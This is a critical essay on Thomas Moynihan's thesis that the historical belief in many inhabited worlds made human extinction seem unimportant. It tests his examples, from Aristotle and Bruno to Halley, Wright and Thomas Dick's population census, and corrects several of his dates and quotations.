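# Thomas Moynihan on belief in inhabited worlds and the idea of human extinction

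## Moynihan's argument: why a crowded universe made extinction hard to take seriously

Cosmic pluralism is the belief that there are many inhabited worlds besides Earth. The idea is ancient, and for about three centuries after Copernicus many educated Europeans took it for granted. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas based in Britain, argues that this belief made human extinction hard to take seriously. Human extinction here means the permanent end of the human species in a universe that carries on without it. If creatures like us live on countless other planets, the universe would still have plenty of them after the ones on this planet died out.

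Moynihan finished an Oxford doctorate on the history of ideas about human extinction in 2018 and turned the research into a book, *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020). His profile page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists him as a research affiliate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The book's second chapter discusses belief in a populated cosmos at length. Moynihan also discusses related ideas in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), an article in the journal *Futures*; an essay for The Conversation (2019); a long 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*; and a 2025 essay for Big Think on scientists who imagined life everywhere. The interview is the most useful of these because the interviewer,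 Robert Wiblin, keeps asking why anybody would have believed in a populated cosmos.

### The principle of plenitude

Underneath the belief in inhabited worlds Moynihan finds an older and more general assumption, the principle of plenitude: whatever can exist or happen does so at some time or place, so that no real possibility goes unrealised for ever. The American historian Arthur Lovejoy gave the principle its name in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and followed it from Plato to the Romantics. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that it comes in three strengths:

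- Whatever can happen will happen.
- Whatever can happen will happen reliably, again and again.
- Everything that can happen is happening right now, and always will be.

The three forms of the rule have different implications for extinction. The weakest allows humans to die out permanently, because they have already existed. The middle form requires that humans exist again after any extinction. The strongest requires humans to exist somewhere at every moment, so if they died out on Earth, others would have to be alive elsewhere.

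All three sound odd now, since we usually assume that plenty of things could have happened but never did. Moynihan's explanation is that ancient philosophers understood possibility differently. They called something possible if it sometimes happens, necessary if it always happens, and impossible if it never happens. On those definitions, plenitude follows from the meaning of "possible", because a possibility that never came about would be impossible. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka reconstructed this idea in Aristotle and, by Moynihan's account, began the modern study of its history. Simo Knuuttila extended that study to the Middle Ages and edited *Reforging the Great Chain of Being*, one of three books that Moynihan recommends in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*.

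Aristotle is Moynihan's chief example. In *De Caelo*, his treatise on the heavens, Aristotle wrote, "Anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable". As Moynihan explains the reasoning for species, if one could disappear and never return, it would already have done so, because past time is infinite. The species still exist, so this can't happen. Aristotle thought much the same about knowledge, writing that each art and science has probably "often been developed as far as possible and has again perished".

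That argument depends mainly on an infinite past, so a Christian who believed in a creation a few thousand years ago couldn't use it. There is also some doubt about whether Aristotle accepted the principle of plenitude. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that nobody who has looked into it much disputes that plenitude was the main way of thinking about possibility until the late Middle Ages. That overstates the agreement about Aristotle. Lovejoy read him as rejecting the principle, and Hintikka argued against Lovejoy's reading. In *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle says that a cloak can be cut up even though it will in fact wear out first, which looks like a possibility that never comes about. The usual reply is that plenitude applies to kinds of thing and not single objects, and cloaks do sometimes get cut even if this one doesn't. If that reply works, the cloak example doesn't weaken Moynihan's argument,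 since extinction is about kinds.

The rival idea, that a thing is possible if it involves no contradiction, came from theologians who disliked the Aristotelian picture because it left God no freedom to make a different world. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline drawn from the book, Moynihan (2020) credits the Persian theologian al-Ghazali with an early version around 1100, and Islamic and Christian philosophers with the full idea around 1300. William of Ockham and others then conducted thought experiments about a world without human minds, but remained confident that God would never make one.

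### Three routes to indifference

Moynihan doesn't lay the argument out as premises and a conclusion. In steps, it goes something like this:

1. Every real possibility comes about at some time or place.
2. Beings like us are possible, since here we are.
3. At least one of the following is true.
   - *Return.* Time has no end and possibilities recur, so if humans vanish they will come back.
   - *Elsewhere.* Many worlds suit beings like us, so such beings are living on them now and will go on doing so.
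   - *Fixed total.* The universe always holds as much good as it can, so a gain in some other place or time makes up for any loss here.
4. So the end of humanity on Earth would remove nothing of value from the universe for good.

Only *Elsewhere* depends on other worlds being inhabited. Moynihan calls the attitude it produces cosmic nonchalance, meaning indifference to Earth's destruction because there are plenty of other earths. *Return* requires only one planet, with no limit on how long humans take to reappear.

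*Fixed total*, which Moynihan calls "invariable value", is the view that nothing that happens on Earth can raise or lower the total good in the universe. He first called it "indestructible value", but changed the name after the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the doctrine also prevents the total from rising, which makes lasting progress as impossible as lasting loss. Moynihan cites two theologians for this view. Augustine held that created things gain and lose goodness while nature as a whole stays good, and Aquinas held that God could not have improved this world without making a different one. *Jesus and the Star Folk* (Echlin, 1998), an article on Christianity and extraterrestrials, reports that both thought only Earth was habitable. Invariable value therefore lasted for centuries without depending on a belief in extraterrestrials.

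The Roman poet Lucretius, an Epicurean materialist, combined *Return* with *Elsewhere*. In *De rerum natura* he wrote that our world is ageing and will one day fall apart, which some readers have taken for an early idea of extinction. But he also wrote that nothing in creation is one of a kind, so no creature can be the last of its line, and that other parts of the universe contain other worlds with their own peoples and wild animals. Moynihan calls passages like the one about the ageing world "false friends" because they look modern until you read on. He also argues that, since the poem is close to atheist, giving up religion can't by itself have been enough to make extinction look grave.

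A fair objection to *Fixed total* is that it proves too much. If the sum of good never changes, then a plague or a massacre doesn't change it either, yet Augustine's readers still minded plagues. People care about what happens near them, whatever they believe about the sum. Cosmic nonchalance has the same limit, since someone who believes in a thousand other earths still has every ordinary reason to dread the destruction of this one. So neither doctrine can explain a complete lack of concern about the end of humanity. They can explain only why people lacked one particular worry, which is that, besides all the deaths, the universe would permanently lose something.

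### Unthinkable, or only unimportant?

Moynihan draws two conclusions from this: that people before the eighteenth century could not conceive of human extinction, and that they could conceive of it but thought it unimportant. He doesn't always distinguish between them. His essay for The Conversation combines both in one sentence, describing extinction as "trivialised to the point of being unthinkable".

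Several of Moynihan's best early modern examples are writers who considered the destruction of Earth and weren't troubled by it. They are good evidence that people thought it unimportant, but they are also evidence against its being unthinkable, since they had to conceive of it to consider it unimportant.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "human". If it means the population of Earth, a pluralist can easily imagine human extinction. If it means a kind of being that lives on many planets, humans die out only when every inhabited world does, and a pluralist who also believes that new worlds replace lost ones will think this can never happen. Such a person could consider the extinction of Earth's population trivial while finding the extinction of humans in the wider sense inconceivable.

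Moynihan's own dates also count against the stronger claim. By his timeline, philosophers had the logical tools to conceive of a world without humans by about 1300, and Ockham was using them. But the phase labelled "cosmic nonchalance" runs from 1600 to 1800. The obstacle in those centuries must have been largely a belief about what the universe contains, or about what God would allow, rather than just a missing concept of possibility. Moynihan could answer that a distinction known to scholastic logicians took a long time to spread, and he does find versions of plenitude in Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz. That seems right, but it only shows that extinction was an unfamiliar thought, not that people were unable to think it.

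In his 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that a single Precambrian rabbit fossil would shake confidence in evolution. His equivalent would be an author of 300 BC writing about humanity's future with the insight and detail of Toby Ord. Moynihan rightly conceded that this test is very lenient. One ancient author saying plainly that humans will end for good and the world will go on would be enough to refute the claim that extinction was unthinkable. The search has also stayed mostly within the Western tradition, which Moynihan counts among the book's faults. He also says the book doesn't sufficiently separate the bare possibility of extinction from existential risk, which concerns how much future value is at stake. The claim that people thought extinction unimportant holds despite these problems, and belief in inhabited worlds matters most to that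 claim.

### Why Judgement Day doesn't count

Moynihan considers extinction and the Christian apocalypse nearly opposites, which is why he dates the idea of extinction to the eighteenth century even though Christians had expected the end of the world since the first. In the apocalypse, God separates the good from the bad, justice is done, and souls live on elsewhere, so the end of the world is the most meaningful event there could be. In extinction, the physical world continues with nobody left to draw a lesson, and the cause may be an accident. Of the non-European traditions Moynihan has studied, the Aztec one comes closest to the idea of extinction, with its belief in a fifth and final sun after which, on some readings, there is no further universe. But in the Aztec belief the cosmos dies along with the people, and until then it depends on their sacrifices.

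Moynihan's contrast between apocalypse and extinction is sound, but he overstates it when he says that nothing is at stake in an apocalypse. A medieval Christian awaiting judgement had an eternity at stake, even though the outcome for the moral order as a whole was never in doubt. Moynihan has since revised part of his view of extinction. In his essay for The Conversation, he treats it as the end of meaning and morality itself. By the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, he thought he had made too much of humanity. He now held that animals and other sentient beings would still have lives that matter, but that no one would be trying to make the world better on purpose.

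### How plenitude came to mean inhabited planets

A second difficulty is that Aristotle, Moynihan's main authority for plenitude, held that there is only one world. Echlin lists him with Parmenides and Plato among the Greeks who dismissed pluralism. Plenitude is consistent with a single world, because it means that whatever is possible comes about, which does not establish that other worlds are possible. In *De Caelo*, Aristotle argued that a second world could not exist because all earthy matter moves by nature towards one centre.

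People can believe in inhabited worlds without thinking that the universe must be full of value. Epicurus based his belief on atoms. MIT Press Reader's *Alien Dreams* quotes a letter in which he says that the number of worlds is unlimited and that "some are similar to this one and some are dissimilar". Lucretius repeated the argument that an endless supply of atoms will produce other worlds. This comes near to plenitude, and Moynihan counts it as such, but here the fullness follows from how much matter there is, not from the idea that goodness requires it. Another basis for the belief is what Echlin calls the "assumption of mediocrity", that conditions elsewhere are much like our own. This is a guess from a sample of one, and each barren planet counts against it. Theologians had a different reason to leave room for other worlds. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned the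 proposition that God cannot make many worlds. He was defending God's power, so his position allowed for other worlds without implying that God had made any.

Plenitude and pluralism therefore had to come together at some point, and Moynihan begins his account of how they did with Copernicus. He thinks the new astronomy at first suited plenitude very well, although the familiar story, which Freud helped to spread, is that Copernicus dealt a blow to human self-esteem. The old cosmos of nested spheres had already been full, with angels in the heavens and demons at the centre. The new one was far bigger, and people filled it by inferring that the stars are suns like ours, that such suns have planets, that planets like ours have life, that some of that life is rational, and that the rational creatures are much like us and share our moral and aesthetic beliefs.

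Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that this reasoning had two versions. The value-neutral one assumes that Earth is typical, while the value-laden one holds that an empty planet would be a waste unworthy of the universe. Writers gave the value-laden version more often. The Big Think essay consists mostly of examples of it, starting with Nicholas of Cusa in 1440, a century before Copernicus published.

Astronomers have since confirmed the step about planets, but cosmic nonchalance depends on the later steps, which are the weakest in the value-neutral version. Microbes on a thousand planets would not replace humanity, and it isn't obvious that intelligent creatures who cared about nothing we care about would either. The more closely other beings must resemble us, the more we have to infer from the single case of Earth. The value-laden version avoids this difficulty because it starts from the premise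 that creation wastes no space on dead matter, and so needs no separate argument that other worlds have rational inhabitants.

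## Writers who thought the loss of Earth would matter little

A writer could believe all of this without ever considering the end of humanity. To show cosmic nonchalance, Moynihan needs people who considered the destruction of Earth, or of everyone on it, and took comfort from the existence of life elsewhere. Some of his cases fit this description, but in others the writer only describes a universe full of life, and Moynihan draws the conclusion about extinction. Several of the quotations also read differently in context.

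### Bruno and Galileo

No one in the sixteenth century was more eager than the Italian philosopher Giordano Bruno to believe that Copernicus's universe was full of inhabitants. In his essay for Big Think, Moynihan quotes a sentence from 1584 in which Bruno argues that leaving the rest of space empty would be "no less ill" than leaving our planet without life. Bruno also believed that planets, stars and meteors had souls. In *A History of the Extraterrestrial Life Debate*, the historian Michael Crowe (1997) takes this as a sign that religious and metaphysical ideas dominated Bruno's thinking. Crowe also denies that Bruno was a martyr for his belief in extraterrestrial life, since the church authorities who burned him in 1600 almost certainly objected more to his denial of Christ's divinity than to his cosmology.

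In this sentence, Bruno starts from the premise that a lifeless Earth would be bad and extends it to everywhere else. He isn't discussing extinction, and if anything his sentence counts against indifference, because anyone who accepts the premise should think the destruction of Earth bad too, however many other worlds there are. Indifference requires the further assumption that something would fill the gap, which Moynihan adds here.

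Galileo is a weaker case. In his essay for The Conversation, Moynihan writes that Galileo declared "in the 1660s" that an uninhabited world is "naturally impossible" because it would be "morally unjustifiable", but Galileo died in 1642. The date might be that of a translation, since Thomas Salusbury's English version of Galileo's *Dialogue* came out in 1661, but the essay names no work. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with what Galileo wrote elsewhere. Crowe puts him with Descartes and Kepler among the Copernicans who were cautious about extraterrestrials. In 1610 Galileo pointed out similarities between the Moon and Earth, but in the *Dialogue* of 1632 he suggested that any life on the Moon must be "extremely diverse and far beyond our imagining", and such creatures could not take the place of humans. Galileo is better left off the list unless someone traces the wording.

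### Halley's hollow Earth and Halley's comets

The English astronomer Edmond Halley appears twice in Moynihan's account. He proposed that Earth is hollow, with smaller spheres nested inside it, and that creatures could live inside. The Conversation essay dates this proposal to 1753, eleven years after Halley's death. History Today's *The Worlds at the Earth’s Core* correctly says that Halley presented the idea to the Royal Society in November 1691 and published it in 1692. Moynihan's later accounts also date it to the 1690s.

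The Big Think essay also has the reasoning backwards when it presents Halley's hollow Earth as a way of maximising living space. Halley wanted to solve a problem with compasses, and he called his paper *An Account of the Cause of the Change of the Variation* of the magnetic needle. Compass needles don't point exactly north, and the error drifts over the years. A magnetised inner sphere turning at a slightly different rate from the outer shell would produce such a drift. Halley remained attached to the theory, and a 1736 portrait shows him holding a diagram from the paper (Royal Society, 2023). The inhabitants were an addition to the theory, and they show how readily a good scientist of the time supposed that empty space must be for somebody, but they have no bearing on whether humans could die out.

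In two short papers of December 1694, printed together as *Some Considerations about the Cause of the Universal Deluge*, Halley suggested that a comet had once struck Earth. The first paper used the collision to explain Noah's flood. It would have thrown the sea across the land, heaped up mountains and shifted the planet's axis. Halley admitted that it was harder to explain how Noah survived than how everything else died. A week later, on the advice of someone whose judgement he respected, he moved the collision back to a time before humans existed, when it might have reduced "a former World to a Chaos" and left the ruins from which ours formed. He added that such disasters might be needed every so often, because soil slowly hardens into stone and stops bearing plants, and a collision would bury it under fresh earth.

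Halley then anticipated the objection that it might seem hard "to destroy the whole Race for the Benefit of those that are to ...". He answered that death is the same to the person dying whether 100,000 others die that year in a plague or only the 25,000 who ordinarily died in London, and that only the survivors find the plague terrible. He finished with Seneca's line that only someone greedy for life would refuse to die when the world is dying too.

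Moynihan describes these papers differently in The Conversation, where he reports Halley as holding that after each cataclysm "human civilisation had reliably re-emerged", and that only this could morally justify the cataclysm. Neither paper contains those words, and the claim doesn't fit the earlier collisions, which Halley finally placed before the first humans. Halley's own text is in some ways better evidence. He considered the destruction of the whole race, expected his listeners to find the idea hard, and tried to talk them out of that reaction, so the conclusion about extinction is his own.

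But Halley doesn't mention other planets. He takes comfort partly from successors on this one, and partly from the thought that mass death is no worse for each person than ordinary death, which would apply to the last humans just as well. That thought leaves out everyone who would never be born, and he needs the successors to make up for them. He also kept both papers out of print for about thirty years, for fear of offending the clergy, so they can't have shaped opinion much before the 1720s.

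### Pope and Wright

Alexander Pope's philosophical poem *Essay on Man* (1733) contains some of the lines that best support Moynihan's argument. Pope wrote that God "sees with equal eye" the death of a hero and the fall of a sparrow, "And now a bubble burst, and now a world". Moynihan calls Pope's view barbaric. He told 80,000 Hours that Pope thought even the destruction of Earth would serve a good end, and that it was just as well that we, like a lamb licking its slaughterer's hand, don't know when it will come.

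Pope believed in other inhabited worlds and plainly imagined worlds ending. But the equal eye is God's, and Pope doesn't ask his readers to see a bursting world as a bubble. The sparrow comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where not one falls without God's knowledge, so the line can mean that God cares about everything equally as easily as that nothing matters much. The lamb, a few lines before the worlds, illustrates each creature's ignorance of its own fate. Pope asks people to trust that God governs well, which would be some comfort about the end of Earth even if no other planet were inhabited.

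The astronomer Thomas Wright of Durham fits Moynihan's argument more closely. In a book of 1750, Wright proposed that the Milky Way looks as it does because of our position among the stars. He also assumed at least ten million suns within view, gave each of them six planets, as in the Solar System then known, and added a hundred million moons, for a total of 170 million bodies. He supposed the habitable ones "filled with Beings of the human Species". He then suggested that the "Catastrophy of a World, such as ours" might be no more to God than a common accident is to us.

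According to Moynihan, Wright thought the end of our planet no more important than "Birth-Days or Mortalities" are on Earth. This combines two of Wright's comparisons. Wright mentioned birthdays and deaths to suggest how often worlds end, writing that general doomsdays may be as frequent out there as "Birth-Days, or Mortality" are here. When he discussed importance, he used the comparison with a common accident, which he hedged with "may possibly" and made from God's point of view. Moynihan's reading is still broadly right, because Wright counted the worlds and immediately concluded that losing one might be a small matter.

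Wright went on to call the idea "chearful" and to wonder why everybody didn't take up astronomy, because it came close to proving that people are immortal. In the following letter he imagined a glorious place at the centre of creation where virtuous people finally go to live. So he expected to survive the end of the world himself, and he thought we would join the people on other planets rather than simply leave them to carry on in our place. This blurs Moynihan's distinction between extinction and Judgement Day, because Wright's doomsdays are accidents of a busy universe, but the souls escape them. Nothing in the passage suggests that he would have been as cheerful about 170 million worlds and no afterlife.

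### Diderot, Smith and two later voices

In The Conversation, Moynihan recounts that someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked whether humans would die out. The French philosopher Denis Diderot said yes, but added that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would evolve again. (The planetary scientist Charles Lineweaver has since criticised the assumption that evolution reliably produces minds like ours.) Evidently, another guest could also conceive of human extinction without difficulty. Later in the essay, Moynihan describes people like Diderot looking up at a cosmos teeming with humanoids, but Diderot's answer at the dinner doesn't depend on other inhabited worlds, because humans could evolve again on the same planet.

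Adam Smith, the economist and moral philosopher, is the least secure of the cases. The Big Think essay quotes him as writing in 1759 that the universe contains "at all times the greatest possible quantity of happiness". This expresses the idea of invariable value well, but it is Moynihan who connects it with extinction. The essay then says Smith found it unthinkable that all the unknown regions of space "may be filled with nothing". In Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* the sentence continues "but endless misery and wretchedness". Smith was describing how melancholy it would be to suspect that no God looks after the universe, and his fear was of suffering everywhere, not of empty space. The passage also comes from the 1790 edition, not the 1759 original.

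The French naturalist Buffon, writing in the mid-1700s, thought it worthier to suppose that rational beings live everywhere than to reduce the universe to "a profound solitude". In the 1840s the Scottish writer Robert Chambers, whom the Big Think essay misnames "Chalmers", wrote that nature aims to put a sentient being, as "a vehicle of enjoyment", in every vacant piece of space. In these quotations both men explain why the universe must be full of life, but neither considers what would follow if Earth were lost.

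That leaves Halley, Wright and Diderot, who considered the end of humanity or of Earth and explained why it was bearable. Pope came close to doing the same. Of the three, only Wright relied on other inhabited worlds. The evidence that educated people believed the universe was full of inhabited worlds is much stronger than the evidence that this belief consoled them.

### Thomas Dick's census

The Scottish minister and astronomer Thomas Dick went further than any of them in putting numbers on the belief. In 1838 he estimated how many people the Solar System could hold by multiplying the surface area of every known planet, moon and large asteroid apart from Earth by 280, the number of people per square mile in England. He considered this density moderate because he thought England could perhaps support twice as many people. He left out the Sun and made no allowance for oceans on other planets,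 but he included both of Saturn's rings and even their edges. By his estimate, the rings alone could hold about 8.1 trillion people, more than Jupiter.

The areas total about 78 billion square miles, nearly 400 times Earth's entire surface. Moynihan gives the resulting population as 21,891,974,404,480, or about 22 trillion. One digit seems to be wrong, because the entries in Dick's table add up to 21,894,974,404,480, which is three billion more.

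Dick put the population of Earth at 800 million and calculated that the other planets could hold more than 27,000 times as many. If Earth's population is rounded up to a billion, the loss of humanity would remove about one part in 22,000 of the total. Two years later Dick estimated the population of the whole visible universe at 60,573,000,000,000,000,000,000, or about 6 × 10²². A billion people would be about one part in 61 trillion of that total. (Neither Dick nor Moynihan calculates these two shares.) The number of zeros is in some doubt, because Moynihan quotes Dick as also calling the figure "sixty quadrillions". Dick used the old British system, in which a billion is a million million and sixty quadrillions would be about a thousand times larger than the figure in digits.

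Dick used the numbers to show how far God's goodness extends, although he, more than anyone, might be expected to conclude that a crowded universe made Earth dispensable. When he imagined Earth in flames in the same book, he wrote that God could raise "new heavens and a new earth" out of the ruins, and didn't mention that trillions of others would be unharmed. The idea of a new earth comes from the Bible and would work equally well in a universe with one planet.

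### Why a smaller share is not a smaller loss

Dick's figures can also be used to test the moral reasoning behind cosmic nonchalance. Suppose that every life has the same value, *v*, and that the value of the universe is the sum over all the lives in it. If *n* people live on Earth and *N* live elsewhere, the destruction of Earth reduces the total from (*N* + *n*)*v* to *Nv*, a loss of *nv*.

If *n* people die on Earth and *N* people live on other planets, the share lost, *n*/(*N* + *n*), gets smaller as *N* grows, but the number lost stays the same. On this reasoning, a billion deaths are as great a loss in a universe with 22 trillion other people as in one with none, just as a fire that kills a family is as bad in London as in a village. If the lives of later generations count as well, the loss is larger, but people on other planets still don't reduce it.

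So the step from "there are many others" to "our loss would matter little" needs a further premise. One possible premise is replacement, meaning that the loss of Earth would lead to extra lives elsewhere. Dick's other planets would have room, since they would need only one more inhabitant per hundred square miles to make up for 800 million people. But the loss of Earth would give the inhabitants of those planets no obvious reason to have more children. The English theologian William Paley supposed a similar kind of replacement on Earth itself. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that Paley, around 1800, defended mice and mosquitoes because they occupy the places where humans don't live, and so keep the value of the world from falling below a certain level. Halley's successors and Diderot's returning bipeds are also replacements, but Diderot's arrive after a gap of several million years, and they don't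 make up for the lives that people would have lived in the meantime.

The loss of Earth would also matter little if God keeps the sum of happiness fixed at its maximum, as Smith's phrase suggests, because something must then make up for any loss. But that guarantee doesn't depend on how many planets are inhabited, so Dick's census doesn't strengthen it.

The argument that Earth's loss would matter little looks stronger if the universe is infinite, as Bruno believed. If there are infinitely many people of equal value, their total value is infinite both before and after Earth is destroyed, so by that measure nothing has changed. But nothing would change if half the inhabited worlds were destroyed either, as long as infinitely many remained. The measure therefore seems faulty, and it gives us little reason to be calm about losing Earth.

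Someone might instead reject sums and judge a loss by comparison with what remains. The simplest way is to consider how well off people are on average. Removing a planet whose people are about as well off as everyone else leaves the average about the same. But Dick believed that there are worlds "where moral evil has never entered" and whose inhabitants never fall ill or die. If so, Earth is probably below average, and destroying it would improve the universe by this measure, a conclusion Dick would surely have rejected.

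The most charitable reading of this nonchalance is that it concerns whether kinds of things survive, not how many people die. Burning one copy of a book is a small loss if there are others, but a great one if it was the last. Moynihan argues similarly in The Conversation that in an infinitely populated cosmos, humanoid beings and their values "can never fully go extinct". On this reading, the billion deaths are as bad as ever, but the universe would still contain reason, love or justice. This view seems respectable, and it fits the particular worry that Moynihan thinks earlier writers lacked.

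It also makes the size of Dick's numbers irrelevant. One other inhabited planet would be enough if its people shared what we value and would last, but trillions of creatures "far beyond our imagining" might not be. Dick was at least confident that the inhabitants of other worlds were like us, as he believed that "there is but one religion throughout the Universe" and that this religion was his own.

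## How the belief in inhabited worlds weakened, and whether the dates fit

Dick published his first census in 1838. By one of Moynihan's accounts, the belief behind it had already been weakening for most of a century. In his essay for The Conversation, Moynihan dates the start of the change to around the time of Diderot's dinner party and names several writers who doubted that the universe was full of people like us.

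### The early doubters

The earliest is Claude-Nicolas Le Cat, who in 1750 wrote a history of the Earth as a cycle of "ruin and renovation". A shocked reviewer asked whether people would live here again after the next ruin. Le Cat replied that our fossils would interest the inhabitants of the new world, "if there be any". Moynihan takes this as a sign that belief in the old cycle of returning humans was weakening. Four joking words are weak evidence for that, although the reviewer's shock suggests that readers expected humans to return in a history of this kind. Le Cat's doubt was about *Return*, and neither he nor the reviewer mentions other planets in the exchange as Moynihan reports it.

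Baron d'Holbach, an atheist who wrote in Paris in the 1770s, provides much better evidence. He mocked the "conjecture that other planets, like our own, are inhabited by beings resembling ourselves". According to Moynihan, he added that this belief had long hidden the possibility that our species could disappear for good. If so, d'Holbach had Moynihan's main idea 250 years earlier, while there were still believers to argue with. But Moynihan quotes only one word of this second remark, "disappear", and the same essay misreports Halley, so the passage deserves a longer quotation.

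In 1830 the German philosopher F. W. J. Schelling called it naive to presume "that humanoid beings are found everywhere and are the ultimate end". Like d'Holbach, he was objecting to the idea that the inhabitants of other worlds resemble us. Neither quotation rules out other kinds of life, but this objection is enough for Moynihan's argument, because cosmic nonchalance depends on the resemblance.

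The German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers suggested in 1802 that the small bodies between Mars and Jupiter were the remains of a shattered planet. He was wrong, but the idea lasted a long time. According to Moynihan's timeline, Joseph-Louis Lagrange tried to calculate the necessary explosive force in 1812, and Olbers himself worked out when to expect the same thing to happen to Earth. Wright had already supposed that worlds end all the time, but Olbers's suggestion was new because the destroyed planet was in our own solar system and nothing had replaced it.

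This troubled the political writer William Godwin, because it meant that God had left part of "his creation" permanently "unoccupied". His unease is evidence that the principle of plenitude still influenced him, since someone who had given it up would have had little reason to be troubled. The broken planet cannot have started him thinking about extinction, because he had asked whether our species would "continue forever" in 1798, four years before Olbers made his suggestion.

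Moynihan's last example is the essayist Thomas de Quincey, who by 1854 was describing the Orion nebula as a gigantic "skull". Moynihan contrasts this with Diderot's day, when the sky was thought to be full of inhabited worlds. The change of mood is striking, but the description doesn't show that de Quincey had stopped believing in life on other planets.

### What geologists found

Moynihan thinks the more important evidence came from underground. *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (Moynihan, 2026) describes what naturalists expected to find there. In the 1720s the French diplomat Benoît de Maillet predicted that anyone who dug to the centre of the globe would find whole cities and human bones on the way. Diggers instead found less familiar animals the deeper they went, no humans in the lower layers, and no remains of life at all in the oldest rocks. Nicolas Steno had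 noticed such rocks in 1669 and inferred that there was a time before plants and animals.

The naturalist John Ray proposed that unfamiliar fossil shells belonged to molluscs still living somewhere deep in the sea. A similar explanation was less convincing for mammoths, but Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that Thomas Jefferson was still confident in the 1790s that they were alive in unexplored parts of America. In that decade the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared large fossil bones with those of living animals and showed that the fossils came from species that no longer existed. He had identified 23 extinct species by 1800.

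These discoveries weakened the case for indifference in two ways. Aristotle had reasoned that if a species could vanish for good, it would already have happened, and the discoveries showed that it had. The lifeless rocks also weakened the argument that an empty planet would be an intolerable waste, because they showed that Earth itself had been empty for ages. There was no longer a good reason to assume that the other planets were inhabited.

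But this shows only that other planets might be empty. Earth did eventually acquire life, and a pluralist could say that other planets had too, or would in time. Moynihan accepts that the geological evidence was about only one planet, and that people kept believing other planets were inhabited until the late 1800s.

Not everyone who accepted that species had died out concluded that they were gone for good. Buffon thought in 1777 that if every living thing died at once, a new living nature "could not fail" to appear, on the same general plan. The geologist Charles Lyell, who greatly influenced Darwin, expected iguanodons to return when conditions suited them. In the 1840s the biologist Louis Agassiz still held that the animals of each era were not descended from those of the era before. If animals can appear without parents, new ones can appear even after all the existing ones have died.

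Darwin explained in 1859 that a lost species can't come back because "the link of generations has been broken". But in a letter of 1860 he supposed that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died, the reptiles would eventually become as highly developed as mammals, and "possibly more intellectual". Moynihan finds that until the 1980s people commonly assumed evolution would sooner or later produce something like us. Then evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs made our existence look like luck.

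### When did the belief collapse?

Moynihan has dated the decline in several ways.

| Source | Dating |
|---|---|
| The Conversation (2019) | The belief starts to come apart in the 1700s, and faster in the 1800s |
| Moynihan's timeline (2020) | "Cosmic nonchalance" from 1600 to 1800, then "cosmic loneliness" from 1800 to 1950 |
| 80,000 Hours interview | People often assume that aliens are like humans until about 1900 |
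| Big Think (2025) | Belief in life everywhere peaks in the late 1800s and fails in the early 1900s |
| Moynihan's latest book (2026) | From the 1600s to the earlier 1900s, many people presume that events on Earth repeat elsewhere |

Some of the dates differ because they mark different changes. Belief in humanlike aliens could weaken while belief in some kind of alien life persisted, and a decline can begin long before it ends. But the timeline describes the late 1800s as a period of loneliness, while the Big Think essay describes the same years as the height of belief in a universe full of life, and these descriptions can't both be true of the same educated public.

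The later dating has better support. In addition to the evidence from Dick and Chambers, the popular French astronomer Camille Flammarion wrote in 1888 that our Sun would one day make way for "other suns, other earths, other humanities". The Big Think essay marks the collapse with a 1926 lecture in London by the cosmologist James Jeans, who said that the conditions in which life is possible are "only a tiny fraction" of those found in the universe. Physicists had also learned that space is full of harmful radiation.

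Not everyone was persuaded. Moynihan quotes a Nobel-winning physicist who wrote in 1929, three years after the lecture, that human development might still be going on billions of years later on some Earth, "it matters not which". In 1953 the American astronomer Kenneth Heuer repeated Dick's census of the Solar System. Using the whole Earth's average population density, about 11 people per square mile instead of Dick's 280, he arrived at 535,092,960,000 inhabitants. Moynihan doubts that Heuer was entirely serious. Also in 1953, the anthropologist Loren Eiseley recalled that half a century earlier many people had believed in an endless time in which "man might arise again and again". He thought the expanding universe had since made that belief untenable.

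### Last men in a full universe

If the belief lasted this long, it can't have stopped people from imagining human extinction, because they had been doing so since the 1750s. David Hume wrote then that humans would share the fate of every animal and vegetable. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a story about the last man in 1805. In 1816, after the eruption of Mount Tambora had dimmed the Sun, Lord Byron wrote "Darkness", in which the Sun goes out and the Earth freezes. That year a newspaper listed ways the species might end, from rising oceans to a planet-wide fire. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills off humanity while the rest of nature carries on. All of this came before 1838, when Dick estimated that trillions of beings lived on other worlds.

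The remaining, weaker claim is that pluralism stopped people from thinking extinction was important. Byron is hard to use as evidence either way. In his poem the stars go out along with the Sun, so it offers no inhabited worlds as comfort. But Hear This Idea also quotes him on a comet coming to destroy the globe "as it often has been and will be destroyed", which sounds like the old belief in cycles of destruction. By Moynihan's standard, Byron may only seem to be expressing the modern idea of extinction.

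The views of two philosophers are harder to reconcile with the claim. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet "the whole of my earthly goods" that at least one visible planet was inhabited, and in the 1790s he warned that humans might find lasting peace only in "the vast graveyard of the human race". The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick judged in 1874, near the height of the belief, that failing to prevent human extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for a utilitarian. Sidgwick's view makes sense if we add up happiness, as in the calculation with Dick's figures, because the happiness lost with humanity is the same whether or not other planets are inhabited.

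Moynihan's best reply is that a few people were early and the consensus changed slowly. He applies to ideas a principle from palaeontology, the Signor–Lipps effect, which holds that the fossil record is so incomplete that nobody should take the oldest known specimen of a species for the first one that lived. A handful of doubters in the 1700s is therefore compatible with a general change of opinion around 1900. His reply is also helped by the fact that the idea of human extinction faced several separate obstacles. Scientists gave up the idea that lost species return to Earth well before they gave up the idea that evolution must produce intelligence.

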